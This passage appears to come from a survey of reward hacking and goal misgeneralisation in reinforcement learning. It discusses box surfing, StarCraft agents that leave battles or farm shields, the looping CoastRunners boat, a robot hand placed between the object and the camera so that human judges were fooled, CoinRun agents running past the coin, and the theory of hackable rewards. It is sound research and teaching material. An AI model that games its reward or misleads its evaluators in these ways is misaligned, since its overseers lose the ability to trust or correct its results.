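| 5 | about 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 6 | later still | Hiders lock all the boxes they are not using before they build |

In the first four stages, the agents used the objects much as the designers had hoped. Baker and colleagues thought the fourth would be the last, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. The fifth, which they call box surfing, surprised them, and the sixth was an ordinary defence against it. The team admits in *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's web article about the project, that they had not known their environment supported some of these strategies.

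In a separate measurement, the standard set-up took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have had no sign that surfing was possible. Other versions never got that far. In one, the researchers changed the separate network that estimated during training how well each agent would do. This network normally had information about the whole world, but when they limited it to what the agent could see, the agents never got beyond using ramps with the same amount of computing. Finding no exploits in a short or weak training run is therefore poor evidence that a simulator is sound.

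### Running away, surfing and pushing ramps through walls

The first exploit appeared in early versions of the hide-and-seek game, where the ground had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and kept running backwards. They always won because they had a head start and never had to turn round. This broke no law of physics, but the designers had neglected to limit the play area. The designers then added walls and a penalty for going too far outside.

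This stopped the endless running but not the use of shields. In later tests, Baker and colleagues put one agent on each team and removed the walls and rooms, but kept the limit on how far agents could go. The hiders never got beyond the second stage, and in most of these tests they ran about with boxes as movable shields. Randomly placed walls did more than the boundary to bring out the behaviour the designers wanted, because they made building a shelter worthwhile.

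Box surfing relied on a flaw in how the agents moved. The simulation moved an agent by applying a force directly to it, whether or not it was touching the ground. Grabbing a box tied the agent to it, so an agent that stood on a box, grabbed it and chose to move carried the box along. People walk by pushing against the ground, and someone standing on a box cannot move it along by pulling on it, because the push of their feet cancels the pull.

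An obvious fix would have been to apply the force only when the agent was on the ground, but Baker and colleagues left surfing in the published environment. The hiders learned to prevent it by locking the boxes. Their reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider.

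The hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics. Simulators of this kind usually let solid objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. A hard push into a corner probably made the ramp overlap the wall so deeply that the simulator pushed it out on the far side. In a simpler version of the game, agents lost reward if they took an object outside the play area, which would discourage the trick without fixing the physics.

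One variant of the game shows how much the word "exploit" depends on what the designers wanted. The hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers were completely surprised but admired the teamwork. The strategy kept the food safe without relying on a flaw in the simulated physics or breaking the rules, which only stopped the seekers from moving themselves.

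### Playing against a model of Doom

People had written the physics of all these worlds. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) had neural networks learn it instead. One of their tests used the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network learned to compress each picture from the game into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict what came next. Together they could stand in for the game, so a small controller could train entirely inside the imitation before the researchers moved it to the real game.

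In the first experiments, the controller moved in ways that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved to make it disappear. This does not work in Doom. The predicting network had learned from games played with random actions, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reached. The controller also received that network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Training could therefore find movements that changed this state in the controller's favour.

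The error was spread through the weights of a network, so the researchers could not fix it by correcting a line of code. Instead, they adjusted a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are. Suppose the model gives a fireball a 1 per cent chance of appearing and the only alternative is no fireball. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds of 1 to 99 with their square root, about 1 to 10, so the chance becomes about 9 per cent. A trick that relies on the model being almost certain then fails more often, and the controller has more reason to learn to dodge. Too much randomness would presumably make the game impossible to learn.

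### The soldiers who left the battle

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues set up small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II to test whether agents could learn to cooperate. A separate agent controlled each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy. In the first experiments without extra rewards for intermediate steps, the reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

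When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the soldiers run out of the area where the agents had control. The game's own program, a fairly good player, then took over and fought the battle for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, described this to Dharna and colleagues. The reward was accurate, because the soldiers' side really was winning. The flaw was in the connection between the training software and the game, and the team fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

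The published version also closes a similar loophole. StarCraft soldiers normally return fire without orders, so an agent could do some fighting while standing still. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents copies of the soldiers that attack only on command. In other experiments, which rewarded damage to the enemy, agents let enemy shields recover so that they could damage the shields again.

### A humanoid that had no need of its feet

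Researchers who teach simulated humanoids to walk usually end a trial when the body drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes it easier to work out which actions earned reward. Without the cutoff, a humanoid that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would lose reward for wasted effort, which would lower the estimated value of the good steps before the fall.

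Batra and colleagues removed this rule in an experiment with the algorithm from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which looks for many different ways of moving as well as fast ones. The algorithm distinguished gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and the researchers assumed a share of zero for both feet was impossible. But the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

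Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues wanted to keep walking even with broken legs. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination of times the six feet could spend on the ground. For the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

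The humanoid's movement, as Dharna and colleagues describe it, doesn't require a bug in the physics engine, although they list the humanoid among agents that exploited such bugs. A real body could probably shuffle along on its hips too, though perhaps not as smoothly. The algorithm was also searching for unusual gaits, including ones that used the feet as little as possible. The humanoid is better evidence that the height rule had kept workable ways of moving from being found than that agents defeat their designers' purposes.

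### How much the anecdotes prove

These cases show that unintended behaviour can happen, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. *AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues, has 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. The sequel also covers systems pretrained on human data, and mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. Both teams chose stories because they were surprising, and neither could count the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the first collection's 32 stories could have come from a thousand experiments or a hundred thousand.

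Dharna and colleagues conclude that inventive and even mischievous behaviour is normal for AI agents, but their sample cannot support that conclusion. Lehman and colleagues also call such outcomes ubiquitous, though they are more careful in suggesting a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised. Ordinary papers understate how common such behaviour is, because researchers usually fix the bug, run the experiment again and report only the version that worked.

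A useful count of flaws would start from a fixed set of simulators, train agents in each in the same way and inspect every result. Baker and colleagues did a little of this within one game. They tried seven combinations of randomness in the team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls, and the agents reached the box-surfing stage in three of them. All seven shared the flaw that made surfing possible, so the results give some evidence about when agents find a flaw but can't be used to estimate how common flaws are.

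The anecdotes are stronger evidence about causes. If designers repair a suspected flaw and the behaviour stops, the flaw was probably responsible. Similar tricks have also appeared independently, which strengthens the evidence. Both Sims and Krcah bred creatures that benefited from falling over, and two different algorithms produced robots that moved without using their feet. The anecdotes are less reliable on small details. For instance, Dharna and colleagues describe the fleeing hiders carrying a wall, whereas Baker and colleagues' paper mentions boxes.

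Both collections also miss any exploit that nobody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because the landings were too good too soon, but the StarCraft agents' rewards rose as they would have if the agents had been learning to fight. The researchers discovered the exploit only by watching the battles, and even then they could have missed a trick that looked like ordinary play.

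## Strategies that raise the score and miss the aim, 2016 to 2024

The StarCraft soldiers who ran out of the battle were still on the winning side. But an agent can also earn more and more reward while the result its designers wanted gets worse, even if it stays inside its simulated world and breaks none of the rules.

### The boat in the lagoon

The goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong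 way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Discounting shows why such a loop can win. Suppose circling earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling forever is then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Suppose finishing earns 50 and ends the game, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. For a boat n steps from the finish, the bonus is worth 50 × 0.99ⁿ. Even if targets along the course also earned 1 per step, racing to the finish would be worth 100 − 50 × 0.99ⁿ in total. At any distance, that is less than the 100 the boat would get by hitting targets forever at the same rate. A bigger bonus could make finishing worth more, but the size needed depends on the course. If the finish is 100 steps away and there are no targets on the way, the bonus has to be more than 273.

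The bicycle that rode in circles had the same kind of incentive, but its designers had added the reward that caused the problem. The boat's points came with the game, and they work well enough for people, who understand that they are supposed to race. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon or with its targets arranged differently.

### A brick, a shield and a camera

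In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Agents rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, so the researchers added smaller rewards, including one for raising the first brick at least 3 centimetres above the table.

In one version, the program measured the brick's position from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its underside. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the underside, and so collected the reward for lifting without having to lift the brick.

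Another of Popov and colleagues' agents picked up the brick but would not stack it, because stacking meant giving up the reward for holding the brick before earning the reward for stacking it. Suppose 100 steps remain, holding earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1 per step. Holding the brick throughout earns 25. Stacking could earn nearly 100, but an agent that succeeds only one time in ten, and otherwise gets nothing, can expect less than 10. Stacking was still the best way to earn reward, and a more skilful agent would have found it, whereas more skill would only have made the boat better at circling.

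In the StarCraft battles, the default reward gives agents points for damage, kills and victory. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the values as 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. Some soldiers have shields that slowly regrow, so agents could earn points for damaging the same shield more than once. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared enemies they could have killed, let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again.

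The last kill and the win together give a reward of 210. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay lowers the value of that reward by 2.1. If each point of damage adds 1 to the reward, the agents get more reward by delaying whenever they can do more than 2.1 points of fresh damage per step.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) documents the same exploit in the public version of the benchmark. The agents controlled three soldiers that could shoot from a distance, against five that had to fight at close range. The agents soon won almost every battle, but then their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

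Designers who can't write down the right reward can ask people to judge the behaviour instead. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips of the agent, a program worked out a reward that fitted these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it was holding the object.

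Dharna and colleagues describe this as deception. But the agent needed no concept of a judge, because training reinforced whatever the judges preferred in the clips. The judges knew what a grasp was, but they saw each attempt from only one angle.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, takes many hours to finish, and an agent can press buttons tens of thousands of times before it achieves anything important. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program kept small copies of past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

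The agent soon found its way out of its starting room, then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Ten moving things with four positions each can make about a million different screens, so the agent could keep earning reward for new screens without going anywhere. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

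Whidden later worked with Pleines, Addis and colleagues on *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They rewarded the agent for visiting new places on the map instead of for seeing new screens. It also earned reward for story events, healing and the levels of its Pokémon. To find out what each reward did, the researchers removed some rewards or changed their size, and trained five agents on each version. The standard agent began with the Pokémon Squirtle, and other versions began with Bulbasaur or Charmander.

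| Version | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City | Average number of heals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 85% | 13 |
| No reward for new places | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ten times the reward for new places | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no reward for healing | 97% | 26% | 9 |

With ten times the reward for new places, the agent did almost nothing but explore, and it avoided battles because they used up steps. The Bulbasaur agent fought nearly endless battles with a bat-like Pokémon. Each could drain health from the other, and the agent earned a reward every time Bulbasaur's health went up but lost none when it went down, so it gained reward from each cycle.

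Removing the healing reward also caused problems. Agents stopped visiting the centres that heal Pokémon, where defeated players also restart, so each defeat sent them back to the first town. The standard agent beat the second gym leader in 7 per cent of games, down from 27 per cent with the reward. That difference is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, but the rise from 13 heals to 399 is too large to dismiss.

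Discounting led one agent to consistently choose Charmander as its first Pokémon, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Getting to Squirtle took one more step. The discount factor was 0.997 and beating the leader took more than 3,000 steps, so at the moment of choice the reward of 2 for that victory was worth only about 0.0002, whereas delaying an immediate reward of 2 by one step reduced its value by 0.006.

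### What happens when agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They used four environments: the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID, and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each, they defined a true reward to represent the intended goal. They wrote nine flawed rewards across the four environments, each of which gave part of the goal the wrong weight, measured something related instead, or covered only part of the road. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

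In five of the nine cases, optimising the flawed reward eventually lowered the true one. In four of these, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with large ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second but slow to 25 to let one car in. All 21 cars then travel at 25, so the average is 25. If that car stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the agent earns more reward even though the car never completes its journey.

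The change was hard to predict from the small networks' results. The true reward also tended to fall when Pan and colleagues trained agents for longer, let them control their actions more finely or gave them better information, though sometimes only slightly.

A flawed reward can also look good before training. In most of the cases, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, and agents still exploited the difference. A correlation describes only the behaviour measured so far, and training can produce new behaviour for which the two rewards diverge. Very strong correlations did seem to protect against this.

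Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect detection scores 100.

The researchers designed these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. Whether the insulin result is a failure also depends on whose goal counts, and many patients would consider it a success. The supposedly flawed reward measured the patient's health risk, while the true one measured the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In Riverraid, larger networks generally flew better and improved on both rewards, although some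 agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level and let them collect reward for surviving.

### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a designer can leave out some details of the goal without doing any harm. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, an agent can never do worse on the true reward by doing better on the simplified one.

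Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True worth of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reward given | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen |

The safe cases in the table are safe only if the robot always or never cleans each room. They may not be safe if it can also clean a room with some probability. In the first row, where cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time does work worth 1.5 but earns 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, six times out of ten, it does work worth 0.6 and earns 0.6, so its reward goes up while the house gets dirtier.

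Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in any world with a finite number of states and actions if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank the policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. The only exceptions are rewards that rank every policy in the same order and rewards that give every policy the same total. The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell are safe because they leave the order unchanged. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum. But if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always a safe reward that ranks them somewhat differently from the true one.

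This test is very strict. A reward fails if it misorders any two policies, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find them. It also fails if it leaves out something good. A reward for washing dishes is hackable, for example, because the agent would earn nothing for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and wrote in 2022 that designers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice with some care. The theorem shows that a loophole almost always exists, and Pan and colleagues' experiments give some idea of when agents find one.

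Later work has loosened the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024, which covers only rewards that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. A reward can therefore pass without leading to the best possible behaviour. The 2025 paper proves that the rewards its repair method produces are not hackable in this sense, so maximising them gives a result at least as good as the reference policy's, though not necessarily a good one.

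*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how stronger optimisation can increase the effect of a small error. It treats a learned reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training data. Suppose the reward is 80 per cent quality and 20 per cent spurious feature. An answer with a quality of 1 that lacks the feature scores 0.80, while an answer with a quality of 0.9 that has the feature scores 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. A system that starts out equally likely to choose either answer might, after gentle optimisation, choose the worse one 77 per cent of the time. With five times the optimisation pressure, it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

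### Move 37

The search that finds loopholes also finds good ideas, so suppressing every surprise would be a mistake. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn to make that move on the third or fourth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since improved by studying such moves.

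AlphaGo and the boat in the lagoon both learned strange behaviour by trial and error, but only AlphaGo's reward matched its designers' aim. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so any legal move that made winning more likely was welcome. The boat was rewarded for hitting targets, which its designers cared about only as a sign of good racing.

In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm that learned to farm shields also found a good strategy using the same kind of reward. In another StarCraft battle, it controlled six soldiers against 24 weaker enemies. One or two soldiers drew most of the enemies away and died, while the others hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. The benchmark's designers had expected a good player to hold a narrow passage. Both strategies were unexpected, but shield farming lost battles and this one won them, a difference that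 showed in the win rate because it measured the goal separately from the reward.

Rewarding the right outcome may not be enough, because designers often also care how an agent reaches it. The soldiers who ran out of the battle did win, but the researchers wanted agents that could fight. Krakovna and colleagues are right that no objective test classifies every case, since some designers find out what they want only after they see what the agent has done.

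### Why repairs leave other loopholes

Most repairs start by changing the reward. For the flipped brick, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top be above its underside and that its underside line up with the top of the other brick. *PokeRL* (2026), a more recent Pokémon project, added penalties for standing still, pressing the same button repeatedly and moving in loops. Its designers needed several attempts to find penalties mild enough not to overwhelm the other rewards.

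Such changes remove the behaviour that someone noticed, and training then favours whatever scores best under the new reward. In StarCraft, agents trained without the reward for damage had no reason to farm shields, but they ran out of the battle. A reward only for winning is also too rare in most of the battles for agents to learn from. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the default reward so that they can compare results fairly, but this also helps to keep a known loophole in use.

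Changing what an agent or a judge can see has similar limits. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the grasping scene so that judges could see depth. This solved that problem, but the lines would not reveal, for example, a grip too weak to hold the object. A Pokémon agent that received only a list of the things on the screen would not be distracted by moving petals, but Dharna and colleagues point out that it might find another endless source of novelty in the list.

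Popov and colleagues had more success by changing where the agent started. They began some attempts partway through the task, at points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. They could then reward only the finished stack and drop the intermediate rewards that had caused trouble. Their trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. The method requires a demonstrator or an earlier agent that can already do at least part of the task, and it does not correct a flaw in the final reward.

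Human judges can keep correcting an agent as it learns. DeepMind (2017) reported that the judges needed to review only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The corrections have to continue, because an agent that trains against a fixed copy of a learned reward can eventually find errors in that reward. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment on Atari games in which this produced high predicted scores and low real ones. OpenAI also suggested learning a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that the agent could learn the wrong lesson from them. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant even where it is dangerous.

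*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many bad rewards to designers' mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do, and proposes asking the designers questions to find out what they meant. This could catch errors that designers would recognise when asked, but it probably wouldn't reveal possibilities that had never occurred to them.

Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies an agent can use or how hard it optimises. They also advise treating learned rewards as a way to train a policy in a safe setting, and testing the policy before anyone relies on it. That test requires a measure of the intended goal that is separate from the reward used in training. In StarCraft, the win rate provides one, but Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or an epidemic the true reward may be visible only occasionally or not at all.

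## Agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal, 2021 to 2025

A better reward would have stopped the boat from circling in its lagoon. But even a correct reward does not rule out goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a different goal because pursuing it also earned reward in training. People had discussed this possibility online since at least 2016, but Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in deep reinforcement learning.

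### Running past the coin

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond hazards and monsters. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on thousands of them and test it on new ones.

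Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. In training, going right had always led to the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing it may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

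Aiming to go right and aiming to reach the wall at the end would both explain this behaviour. To find out which fitted better, Langosco and colleagues made it possible to pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The training algorithm also used a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each situation and guides changes to the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had always been, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. It had therefore learned to value the wall, even though the policy it guided had learned to go right.

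### A corner and a surplus of keys

In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Even with a small region, going to the exact corner would often miss the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

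In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and the agent did well by collecting keys as fast as it could. Keys came to guide its behaviour, much as the lamp that came before the food gained value under Sutton's rule.

The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent often collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

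### A bad guide, useless shields and a felled forest

The agent that followed its partner past the coloured spheres came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a project on agents that learn from others. Each game had a hidden order in which to visit the spheres. The agent earned 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a circuit chosen at random had a 1 in 12 chance of being right, so the agent scored better by watching its partner, a program that knew the order. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a game, and the agent then had to remember the route.

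Nobody rewarded the agent for following its partner, but in training the partner's route was always correct. When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, it did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent also received its past reward as an input, so it had the information to notice that following was a mistake. This is stronger evidence than most such cases because the team that built the agent had not designed the training to produce the fault.

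Shah and colleagues designed their other two games to show the effect. One took place on a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained some agents on games of only 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always present in that time, so shields were nearly always useful.

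In test games of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields worthless. Agents trained on short games kept collecting shields anyway, and though they still ate some apples, they ate fewer than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced play with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

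In the last game, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each tree it cut down on a grid that could hold ten. New trees were more likely to appear when more were standing. The chance on each step was about 29 per cent with nine trees left, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning throughout the game, which never restarted.

At first the agent cut few trees, so cutting faster always brought more reward. As it became more skilled, it cut down almost every tree, and cutting faster no longer paid off. It then went for a long time with hardly any reward before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. When the researchers reduced the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the forest never recovered.

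### When an agent can learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations. An agent that has only memorised a series of moves will fail when its environment changes. Second, another goal must be correlated with the intended one during training but diverge from it later.

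*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. Then a training process that can produce any capable agent that behaves optimally in training can produce one that pursues the second goal.

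An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals do not match perfectly in training. In the short games with monsters, apples earned reward and shields never did, which was evidence against collecting shields for their own sake. But an agent that overvalued shields still scored well, so training did little to correct it.

These conditions are easy to meet, since most complicated tasks need varied training and contain many things that accompany success. Meeting them makes it possible, but not certain, that an agent will learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that they can achieve more often. Going right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, and the agent can make progress on every step.

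### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with only a little further training, compared with learning from scratch. A coin-chasing agent that had forgotten how to jump would fail this test, so its low score would not count as goal misgeneralisation. The tree-cutting agent is a doubtful case by this standard, because it took a long time to learn restraint. It had also never encountered scarcity, so its first disaster looks much like an ordinary mistake by an agent that is still learning.

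Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares two explanations of the agent's path. In one, the agent is heading for some square on the grid. In the other, it is a simple device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. The test calculates how probable the path is under each explanation, averaged over all possible goals or devices. The researchers tried it on paths they had scripted.

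| Scripted path | Probability that the path was goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 99.99% |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 99.99% |
| Random wandering until the path meets a memorised route | 7% |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 99.99% |

The test correctly classified the wandering path as a loss of ability. However, it cannot distinguish a right goal from a wrong one without also checking the reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be. The scripted paths were also easy cases. In larger worlds it is hard to list the possible goals and decide how likely each one is, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

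A simpler check is to score the same behaviour on both goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), with mice that had learned to go to a corner. The mice did well in ordinary mazes. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, they scored badly for reaching the cheese but well for reaching the corner, which showed that they could still find their way around. The check works only if the researchers have already guessed which wrong goal to score.

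### Whether the goal is only the observer's description

Shah and colleagues largely accept the objection that, because any behaviour fits some goal, "the agent's goal is to go right" is just an observer's way of describing what the agent does. Their definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system's behaviour as if the system had beliefs and goals. They also allow that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and that the goals that fit can differ between settings.

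A description of an agent's goal can still be right or wrong about what the agent will do next. "Go to the wall" fitted everything the CoinRun agent had done until the wall became permeable. The agent then kept going right, which fitted "go right" but not "go to the wall". The goal suggested for the key collector, to gather as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, is a weaker description because it would fit many different paths.

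The best evidence that such descriptions can predict new behaviour comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some learned to reach only one object, such as a red cross, while others went on to learn to reach a second. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, testing 276 pairs in 100 mazes each.

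If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object should be enough to predict its choices. In Brown and Young's formula, the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73 per cent of the time, and a ring over a diamond 73 per cent of the time. Each choice has odds of about 2.7 to 1, and multiplying them gives about 7.3 to 1, so the agent should choose the cross over the diamond about 88 per cent of the time.

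The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. However, the scores summarise behaviour, and a simple habit of moving towards certain shapes could produce them.

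Researchers can sometimes read the rule an agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. The agent trained in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, and the tree showed that it had learned a way through that one layout rather than a general rule for reaching the goal. Most policies are large neural networks, which are much harder to read, though researchers have examined one trained on mazes with cheese.

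### Which feature the agent comes to value

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young found that shape generally had more influence than colour. They attribute this to the type of network they used, which is known to favour shape in other tasks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues used the same broad type of network. The particular colours and shapes probably matter too, since in Brown and Young's mazes a cross had much more influence than the colour black.

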